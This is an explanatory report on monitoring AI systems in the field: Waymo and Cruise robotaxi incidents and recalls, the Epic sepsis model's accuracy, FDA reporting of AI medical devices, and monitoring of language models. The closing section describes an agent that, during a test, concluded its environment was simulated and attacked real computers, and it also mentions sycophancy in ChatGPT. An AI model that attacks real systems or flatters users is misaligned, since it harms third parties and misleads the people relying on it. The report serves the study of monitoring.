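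In San Antonio the sensors did their part. The car detected the hazard in time to slow down, so a better detector would have changed little. The mistake lay in the response, though stopping for every puddle would not be right either. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that the water is too deep. Driving into deep water does harm C, and stopping for a harmless puddle does harm c, for instance because another driver runs into the back of the car. Stopping is the better choice if p · C is greater than (1 − p) · c, which means

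p > c / (c + C)

If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop as soon as p, the probability that the water is deep, exceeds about 1%. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. At either threshold, the car should stop even though the water is probably shallow. Slowing down first is sensible because it gives the car time to improve its estimate, but it won't keep the car out of deep water if the car then continues while the depth is still in doubt.

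### Freeway work zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five more such events occurred on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the events to a failure to recognise the signs. The Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of and response to closures.

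On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes where construction was under way. The report gives two causes but does not specify which applied to each car. Either the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, as in the San Antonio flood, the car may have detected the danger and still driven into it.

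Elliot Slade, a passenger that day, described construction signs, lights and police in the distance and said that the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. His account spread on social media on 19 May, the same day the Field Safety Committee met and restricted freeway driving again. It is unclear from the recall report whether Waymo learned of the events from its own data or from the public.

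The Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. It covered 3,871 vehicles, and all the driverless ones received new software between 16 and 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one. According to the report, the return to freeways began on 25 June, but SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported on 30 July that Waymo was only then resuming the service, beginning in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers, but neither source explains the difference.

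The incursions resumed in the autumn. Citing Waymo's later recall documents, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury.

Two incidents drew the attention of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

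On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incursions happened after Waymo had taken corrective measures for those in May. The order stays in force until Waymo demonstrates that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other such situations. Waymo then paused driverless freeway service in its other markets too, but kept its cars running on city streets. In May it had pulled them off the freeways one day after the seven incursions. The public accounts do not include a reason why Waymo did not pause freeway service between the incursions of 5 November and those of 9 November.

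The effect of the June update is hard to estimate. Waymo's report lists 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, or 0.34 a day. The later documents list 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or 0.28 a day. If the incursions were independent, these counts would be consistent with any change in the daily rate from a fall of almost two-thirds to a rise of almost 80%. Clusters, such as the seven incursions on 18 May, make the uncertainty larger. Waymo had also added Austin to its freeway network in September, so the cars may have met more closures in the autumn. A fair comparison would divide the incursions by the number of closures the cars encountered, but the June report does not give that number.

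On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls that each appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for that problem and is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

The other recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the 8 May crash that led to it. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, a date The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms.

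### School buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed correctly but then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the fault before. The new release changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off. Miles driven on an old version may therefore be weak evidence of how a new one will behave.

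Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, shortly after the release had reached most of the fleet. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo did not determine until later that this was the first case of a wider fault. In October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in how often cars passed buses with the arm out. The Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent update on 30 October, and all affected cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. The recall, decided on 2 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

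NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The car, also on 22 September, had stopped for a school bus and then driven around the front of it while children were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. One filmed event was enough to support that inference, because it would be an odd coincidence if the only such event had been caught on camera.

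Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo told it about software updates, as Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, because the rollout took until 17 November. The rollout cannot explain the later violations, which brought the district's count to 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

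In one of the later cases, the immediate cause was instead a remote assistant's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, described the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

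The car's software was right to stop and ask for help when it needed confirmation, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer. An update to the car's reasoning alone would not have prevented this. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

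A majority of incidents after the update is compatible both with an update that did nothing and with one that removed most of the incidents, so it does not by itself show that the update failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair was complete. If NHTSA's count runs up to the query, the period after the repair contains roughly 36 school weeks. With an unchanged number of incidents per week, about 80% would fall after the repair. An even split would mean that the weekly number had fallen by 75%. Growth in the fleet would also have increased encounters with buses.

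In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and how the company had first learned of each incident. Outsiders still cannot calculate a rate because NHTSA marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the query document. Waymo's own figure is also limited. A citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and schools are closed for much of the summer, so a period without citations is weaker evidence than a period without incidents.

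### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A car with a human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

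Pulling over is a common fallback because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case, pulling over caused additional harm, and staying still would have been safer. A rule to prevent this would have to keep the car still whenever the software cannot establish what the car has hit. A rule that applied only to collisions with people would not have helped, because the software had not detected the person under the car.

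Cruise's reporting also failed. Staff knew about the dragging by the next day, when they met regulators, but the company's first written reports to NHTSA left it out. The California DMV said it learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out what it showed.

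The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. A later California State Assembly document lists Cruise as having lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

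Within hours, Cruise had the video and vehicle data from its monitoring, which were enough to reveal the hazard, but regulators could not act until they learned of it.

### How fast the repairs came, and whether they held

The table compares Waymo's response times, counted from the first event that the company or the press has disclosed.

| Hazard | First restriction or update | Software update complete | Afterwards |
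|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | Same day | Not by 6 May, day 16 | Cars stuck in Atlanta on day 30 |
| Freeway work zones | Day 9 or soon after | Day 79 | More incursions from October |
| School buses | Day 44 | Day 56 | More violations, at least one with a different immediate cause |
| Officers' hand signals | About four months | Day 182 | Not known |

Restrictions came faster than software updates, but a restriction works only if someone predicts where the hazard will appear. The weather limits depended on a warning coming before the flood, and the measures taken after the Phoenix incursions did not keep cars out of closed lanes in the Bay Area.

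In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, safety engineer Philip Koopman points out that Waymo kept operating after quick fixes for floods, school buses and work zones, and that further incidents followed each time. He argues that Waymo should have started an urgent investigation after the first incursion on 11 April, instead of waiting for five more. He also notes that all three recalls came after prominent news stories, but concedes that this does not prove the stories caused them.

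The filings support his criticism of the fixes more than his suspicion about publicity. Waymo restricted the fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood, and its committee was reviewing the Phoenix incursions a month before the passenger's video spread. A recall is also a legal notice, so its date does not always show when the company acted. In the school bus case, the cars had the update more than three weeks before Waymo filed the recall.

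Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes Waymo describing the recalls as "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology. Waymo has called the November freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and points to its low crash rate compared with human drivers. The crash rate does not address the DMV's complaint that a known hazard had returned after a repair, because a car can enter a work zone many times without crashing.

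### What an input monitor could have caught

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would have added little in San Antonio, where the car had already detected the water. It would also have added little in the school bus cases, because the cars recognised the bus well enough to stop or slow for it, then misjudged whether they were blocking it. When passing traffic hid the officer, the camera presumably showed an ordinary clear junction, so a monitor that examined each image separately would have found nothing unusual. The car needed to keep the order to stop in memory until somebody cancelled it.

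Some cars failed to recognise closure signs or cones in work zones. An out-of-distribution monitor might have caught this if the layout was unusual enough. But signs and cones are common on American roads, so these may have been errors on familiar inputs, which such monitors tend to miss. A check against the published closure schedule would be more reliable for planned work because it does not depend on the camera. Waymo's measures to keep cars out of planned work zones appear to take this approach. Such a check cannot help when a closure is missing from the schedule or when a police car slows traffic without notice.

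The Cruise crash is the best argument for an input monitor. A driving system's training data probably contain few recordings of a person trapped under the car. A monitor that flagged the readings after the impact as unfamiliar could have kept the car where it was. However, results on fixed datasets give reason to doubt that any existing monitor would have flagged them.

Fleet statistics worked better for the school bus violations than input monitoring could have, because Waymo's engineers noticed that the violation rate had risen after a release. Measuring that rate requires a rule that specifically detects school buses with the stop arm out, because a car that passes one with no sign of uncertainty may not brake hard, ask for help or do anything else that would make a general-purpose trigger save the recording.

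Outside reports matter most in that situation. The bus in the NTSB's case had cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. Such cameras let a school district count violations without relying on Waymo's software or its choice of triggers. Few other hazards have a similar independent record. For floods and work zones, the public had to rely on passengers, bystanders and the police, who see only a small share of what a fleet does.

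### Hazards that leave no public record

Case reports over-represent monitoring that failed or came late. If Waymo's engineers find a fault in test drives or in the first week after a release and fix it before anyone outside the company notices, there may be no recall and no news story. From public reports alone, an outsider could not tell a company that had removed 100 hazards for every one that became public from a company that had removed none.

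An earlier Waymo recall gives a partial view of such work. Between 2022 and 2024, the company's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers. According to its recall report, Waymo had already identified the problem internally and was working on updates when NHTSA began to examine it. All affected cars had the new software by late December 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. The recall followed in May 2025. The public might not have heard of the fault without NHTSA's inquiry.

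The company under scrutiny writes the chronologies, which include dates and decisions but rarely the number of staff who reviewed the recordings, the triggers that fired or the number of similar events the monitoring missed. The counts can also conflict. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, while Bot Mutiny found eight citations from the district in NHTSA's summary and could not explain the difference.

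The cases also can't be used to rank companies, because an operator with poorer data than Waymo might have the same fault and find fewer cases. The 13 freeway incursions in Waymo's June report don't show whether its cars entered one closure in 100 or one in 10,000. Six of the 13, all in Phoenix, became widely known only because the events in California led to a recall.

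## Medical AI in clinical use

Mistakes by medical AI are often harder to find than those of a robotaxi, where a recording shows the car driving into a closed lane. The correct answer may arrive days later or never. Nobody can confirm a prediction of infection until the infection develops or the patient goes home, and if a model and a radiologist both overlook a small tumour, the log contains no error. Clinicians also act on predictions to stop them coming true, so the outcome no longer shows what would have happened without the alert. The harm also tends to be spread thinly over many patients. If an update makes a model miss 1 more case in 100, a hospital with 500 cases a year gets five more late diagnoses a year, among people who were already ill.

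### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Field monitoring in this case means checking how well the model monitors patients.

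Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations at University of Michigan hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but detected only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. This was better than flagging 18% of patients at random, which would have detected about 18% of cases, but about seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. Staff were often already treating the flagged patients who did have it. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about 1 in 38 of all those flagged.

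Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and ignored scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The original model also used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order is a good sign that a doctor already suspects infection, so a model that uses it can score well without giving the doctor new information.

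These results are for a model that Epic has since revised. Version 2, released in 2022, uses a different algorithm, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The researchers tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The table gives the results for version 2, with the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

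| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than the original at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

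Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the results of a standard blood count are available, so the last column excludes patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches 42% of the total.

The thresholds also differ widely, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or receive far more alerts than it expected. The model did worse at the two sites that consisted only of specialist referral hospitals, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Earlier research found that the original model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital could therefore learn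 little from a national average about how the model would perform on its own patients.

The measured rate of false alerts depends on whether researchers evaluate patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 of a sepsis model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. Using one score per patient, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. For patients with sepsis, this method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts. When they instead judged predictions hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly false-alert figure is closer to what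 a nurse on the ward would experience.

Hospitals can reduce the burden of alerts by muting further alerts for a patient after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this but note that it does not make the alerts more accurate. At the Boston hospitals, simulated muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, almost the same as guessing. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alert can mute a later one that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the system with muting turned on, not just the model.

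### When a good alert counts as a false alarm

Suppose the model flags a patient and, in response, a doctor takes blood cultures and starts antibiotics and fluids, which keep the patient's organs from failing. The usual clinical definition of sepsis requires organ dysfunction, so the alert is logged as a false alarm even though it led to effective treatment.

The effect on a hospital's statistics can be large. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. The table shows what the log would contain in three situations where the model makes the same predictions.

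| Situation | Flagged, sepsis recorded | Not flagged, sepsis recorded | Alerts that look correct | Sepsis cases that look caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the alerts | 60 | 40 | 30% | 60% |
| Treatment prevents half of the flagged cases | 30 | 40 | 15% | 43% |
| The same, but 20 other flagged patients are labelled septic | 50 | 40 | 25% | 56% |

In the second situation, the alerts prevented 30 cases of sepsis, but the model looks half as precise as before. If treatment improved and prevented 50 of the 60 cases, only 5% of alerts would look correct. If a hospital retrained the model on this log, its most useful alerts would be counted as errors.

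The third situation adds an error in the opposite direction. Under the definition in the 2026 study, a patient has a suspected infection if staff order a body-fluid culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt both. If a flagged patient's organs are failing for another reason, such as heart disease, the patient then meets the definition of sepsis and the log records a correct prediction. Patients with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats are not counted as cases, so the log doesn't record an error when the model misses them.

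In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the model's measured accuracy in this way, and that the problem has no standard solution. They give two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change significantly when version 2 arrived, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the original model, so the routine around the alerts stayed the same. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the total would not change if alerts prevented 30 cases and added 30 false ones. The comparison between the two versions may also favour version 2. The original ran in the background and staff saw only version 2's alerts, so only those alerts could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as sepsis.

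The cleanest remedy is to run a model silently, so that no one acts on its scores. The Boston hospitals did this, and their per-patient AUROC of 0.86 falls within the range of the four sites with live alerts. That is mildly reassuring, though the hospitals and the tuning differed. But a hospital that already relies on a model cannot easily turn off its alerts, which is why the four health systems in the larger study ruled out a silent run. Withholding alerts from a random share of patients would also give a fair comparison, but some of those patients would miss a warning that might help them.

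Guidance on monitoring does not always account for predictions that change outcomes by prompting treatment. The Norwegian Directorate of Health recommends that hospitals record discrepancies between a model's predictions and actual clinical outcomes. This works well for a model that detects broken bones, because treatment does not change what was on the X-ray. But if a model's alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, the hospital would record a discrepancy even though the model succeeded.

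### Alerts and X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic changed hospitals' patients within weeks, which made it a natural test of monitoring. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) counted the original Epic model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the third week before that case to 21% in the third week after.

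Part of this rise came from a drop in patient numbers. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, and the number of patients across the 24 hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the rise came from an increase in daily alerts, from 953 to 1,363.

At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. A daily count of alerts would also have revealed the change. In a hospital with 500 patients, a rise from 9% to 21% of patients means 105 alerts a day instead of 45, while chance typically moves the count by about 6. A count would not show whether the extra alerts were wrong. Many of the remaining patients were severely ill, and the study did not measure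 accuracy. Wong, Cao and colleagues add that even accurate alerts may have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of a model that looks for 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays. The researchers used 239,235 X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. They tracked the model's AUROC, averaged over all 14 abnormalities, and ran a two-sample test that compared recent images and the model's outputs with earlier ones. The AUROC hardly moved during the first wave, but the two-sample test detected a change both when COVID-19 arrived and when the first wave ended, though with a delay.

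This result does not show that drift tests are better than tracking accuracy. If accuracy really stayed the same, the shift was harmless, and drift tests often flag harmless shifts. The average may instead have concealed some harm. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients from different hospital sites, scores averaged over all abnormalities changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual abnormalities were more likely to change. An average over 14 known abnormalities also does not measure performance on a new disease outside that list.

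Kore and colleagues recommend using both methods. Where correct diagnoses are expensive or slow to obtain, a hospital can use a drift alarm to decide when it is worth paying experts to label a new sample. They also warn that software that extracts diagnoses automatically may become less accurate when the patient population changes, which would make the accuracy figures wrong too.

The test needed a lot of data. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected an increase in the share of male patients only when the increase reached 40%, and with 500 images it never detected one. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day needs 40 days to collect 4,000. Sensitivity also varied for reasons the researchers could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the test, but the increase had to reach 30% for patients over 65.

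A later study of chest X-rays, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), examines what a hospital should do when monitors disagree about whether something has changed. According to the study, current guidance on healthcare monitoring stresses the need to link surveillance to a response agreed in advance. Michigan could respond in 2020 because someone had the authority to switch the alerts off. Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical devices, has urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

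### Adverse-event reports

The main American source of evidence beyond individual hospitals is a database of adverse events run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found only 943 reports for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

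Two products account for 63% of these reports, a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood-glucose monitor (275). The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but its own breakdown does not support this, since the four largest product categories add up to 82%. Either way, most AI devices have few reports or none. Babic and colleagues caution against reading these counts as a ranking. The two manufacturers with the most reports may be more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often each device is used. NHTSA's crash reports have the same gap because they don't include mileage.

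The reports also lack detail. None includes the location of the event, 32% have no date, and 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Some are misleading. Both reports classified as deaths concern users of the glucose monitor, but nothing in either written account suggests that the device was involved. Another report, classified as an injury, describes a heart scan wrongly read as normal, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst.

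Even if reporters filled in the form better, they would still have to judge whether a device malfunctioned, which is clear when a pump stops but often unclear when a model makes a prediction. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. If the model is accurate, about 20 in every 100 such patients should be healthy, so this one case doesn't show that the model is wrong. If only 30 of 100 such patients have the disease, the model is clearly wrong, but the error is visible only across the group, and no single patient's doctor would have a reason to report it.

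Babic and colleagues describe another kind of failure that goes unreported. Doctors who find a model unhelpful may just ignore it, and nobody regards a useless tool as a malfunction. The researchers propose that manufacturers file quarterly updates on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. This would at least direct attention to groups of patients, although manufacturers can report only the changes they know about.

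*From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses, but it stresses that such reports cannot show how common harm is. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that the naming system for medical devices has no codes specific to AI, so researchers had to identify AI devices partly by hand.

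### Recalls

Two studies counted recalls of AI medical devices, using device lists from about the same period. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been involved in 182 recalls. Of the recalls, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% came within a year of the device's clearance for sale, about twice the proportion for comparable devices of all kinds. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

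Both studies link recalls to limited evidence before release. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. In the 2025 study, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). But the devices also differ in other ways. Those that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues found a higher risk of recall when information about a clinical study was missing, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.5 times the risk, which includes the possibility of no effect.

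They also matched the 43 recalled devices to adverse-event reports and safety notices. Usage problems were the most common type, mentioned for 12 devices, followed by software problems for 11 and faulty output for 10. A reported usage problem was not necessarily the reason for the recall.

In the same matching, Ren and colleagues found no adverse-event report in the American database and no safety notice in the European ones for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports or notices. But the result suggests that the public reports gave no warning of about half the recalls, and that the manufacturers learned of those faults another way.

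As with robotaxis, a low recall rate is weak evidence of safety because it leaves out faults that nobody finds or that a company fixes quietly. Lee and colleagues, for example, did not count software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls.

### The FDA's position

The FDA has a settled policy on updates planned in advance, but not yet on how to measure performance in use.

The FDA handles updates through predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application for each one. For example, the maker of an X-ray model might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and specify the tests each new version must pass. The FDA published guidance on such plans in December 2024 and a final version on 18 August 2025,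 according to the National Law Review. The guidance also sets out which changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). *From model failure to system harm* cites a finding that 44.9% of the radiology AI devices authorised by the FDA had received new software versions. Evidence from before release therefore often describes an older model.

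The FDA has mostly asked questions about how AI devices perform in use. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on managing these devices throughout their life, which Al-Faruque summarises in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025). A later FDA agenda put the final version on its lower-priority list, and the guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026). In September 2025 the agency asked hospitals and companies how they measure performance and what should trigger a reassessment, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

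In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that manufacturers might also have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product, which another company may have built and may change. The paper is not binding and drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

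Exchanging testing for monitoring makes sense only if monitoring can find the faults that testing would have found, and adverse-event reports give little reason to expect that. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices, of which the agency has now authorised more than 1,600. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from a group of hospitals, publish the results on a public dashboard and test selected devices itself. The system could supply the counts of use that the adverse-event database lacks, though treatment prompted by the devices will still affect the data. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so if the 12 months begin after that, the full analysis cannot appear before spring 2028.

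## Language models and AI agents in use

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about tax, chest pain and broken code, and their makers cannot list in advance what people will ask. A sepsis model, by contrast, has one task, and a hospital can say which patients it is for. When a language model works as an agent, it also takes actions, such as running programs or filling in web forms, sometimes for hours without human input. Providers need to know when a model behaves badly in use, but comparing its inputs with its training data helps little.

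### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to apply

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor needs a description of familiar inputs to compare new ones against. Developers of large language models mostly do not disclose their training text, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot make this comparison. The developer can, but would learn little, because the training text is so vast that nearly every request resembles something in it, and people expect the model to handle the rest, such as a contract written yesterday.

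The probability that a language model assigns to a text is an unreliable measure of how familiar the text is, as is also true of the likelihoods of image models. A page that repeats one word gets a high probability because it is easy to predict, although few users would write one, while an ordinary list of phone numbers gets a low probability because the digits are unpredictable.

A general-purpose model also lacks a detailed operational design domain (ODD). Its usage policy lists prohibited uses, but not the conditions under which its answers are reliable. The way people use the model can also change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. Such a change can make a known weakness more harmful even if no individual message looks unusual.

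Agents are also difficult to monitor because many of their inputs result from their own earlier actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an agent that attacked real computers during a test. Early on, the agent had concluded that its internet access was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. (Any model used for long enough will encounter dates later than its training data.) Researchers then showed the agent's tool outputs to fresh copies of the same model, one at a time and without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as evidence of a real system. Earlier context can therefore lead a model to misread an input it would otherwise interpret correctly, and checking each input separately would not reveal this.

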